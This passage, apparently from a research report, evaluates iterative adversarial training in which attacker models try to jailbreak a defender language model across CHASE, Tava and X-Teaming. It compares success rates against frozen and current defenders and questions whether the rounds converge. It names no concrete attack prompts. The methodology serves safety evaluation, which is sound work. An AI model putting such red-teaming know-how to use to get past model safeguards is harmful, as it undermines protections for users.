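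These experiments suggest that adding more examples of the failures already found may not be the best way to prevent different ones. However, they didn't involve jailbreaks or an attacker searching for new failures.

### Is the model stronger or the attacker weaker?

When the attacker changes along with the model, the success rate can fall because the model has improved or because the attacker has become weaker. Suppose the first attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time against the first model, and the last attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time against the last model. A developer can learn more by running the last attacker against the first model. If it also succeeds 60 percent of the time, the attacker is as strong as before and the model has improved. If it succeeds only 12 percent of the time, most of the decline comes from a weaker attacker.

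Tava made this comparison by keeping a copy of the original defender. On their first attempt at each request, the untrained attackers succeeded against this copy at most 4 percent of the time, and the final ones between 58 and 85 percent. So the attackers became stronger even as they became less varied. Their median success rate against the current version of the defender, which was training against them, also rose from 4.2 percent over the first three updates to 40.1 percent over the last three. The defender therefore didn't keep up over its twelve rounds of retraining with the attacker, which had twice as many updates.

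Over the three iterations, the share of the CHASE attacker's attempts that got an answer rose from 51 to 62 to 76 percent. The harm score of those attempts fell from 0.47 to 0.24 to 0.22, because most of the later answers were vague or unconvincing. Both the attacker and the defender had changed, so neither trend by itself shows how much safer the defender had become. The five outside methods are a better guide because their procedures stayed the same.

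The same reasoning supports the results for X-Teaming and for the rule-based filter, whose attacker restarted each round with the same abilities. An attacker that doesn't change can't get weaker, so the improvement must be in the defence. The defence may have improved against that attacker only, so the final model also needs to be tested against a newly trained attacker with the same budget as the first. The developer can then compare how much effort the two attackers need per success. Counting the different kinds of attack that succeed would show whether the new attacker has found only one good approach.

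Three iterations are too few to tell whether the rounds are converging on a safe model. Markasserithodi and colleagues see the shrinking gains between iterations as a sign of convergence, but gains also shrink when each round removes a constant share of what is left. The mean harm score fell by 43 percent in the first iteration, 40 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third. β-RoBoost's guarantee relies on each round covering at least a fixed share of the remaining examples, and nothing in CHASE ensures this. If every further iteration removed 29 percent of the remaining score, eight more would bring it from 0.115 to below 0.01, but if the share keeps falling, the score could level off well above zero.
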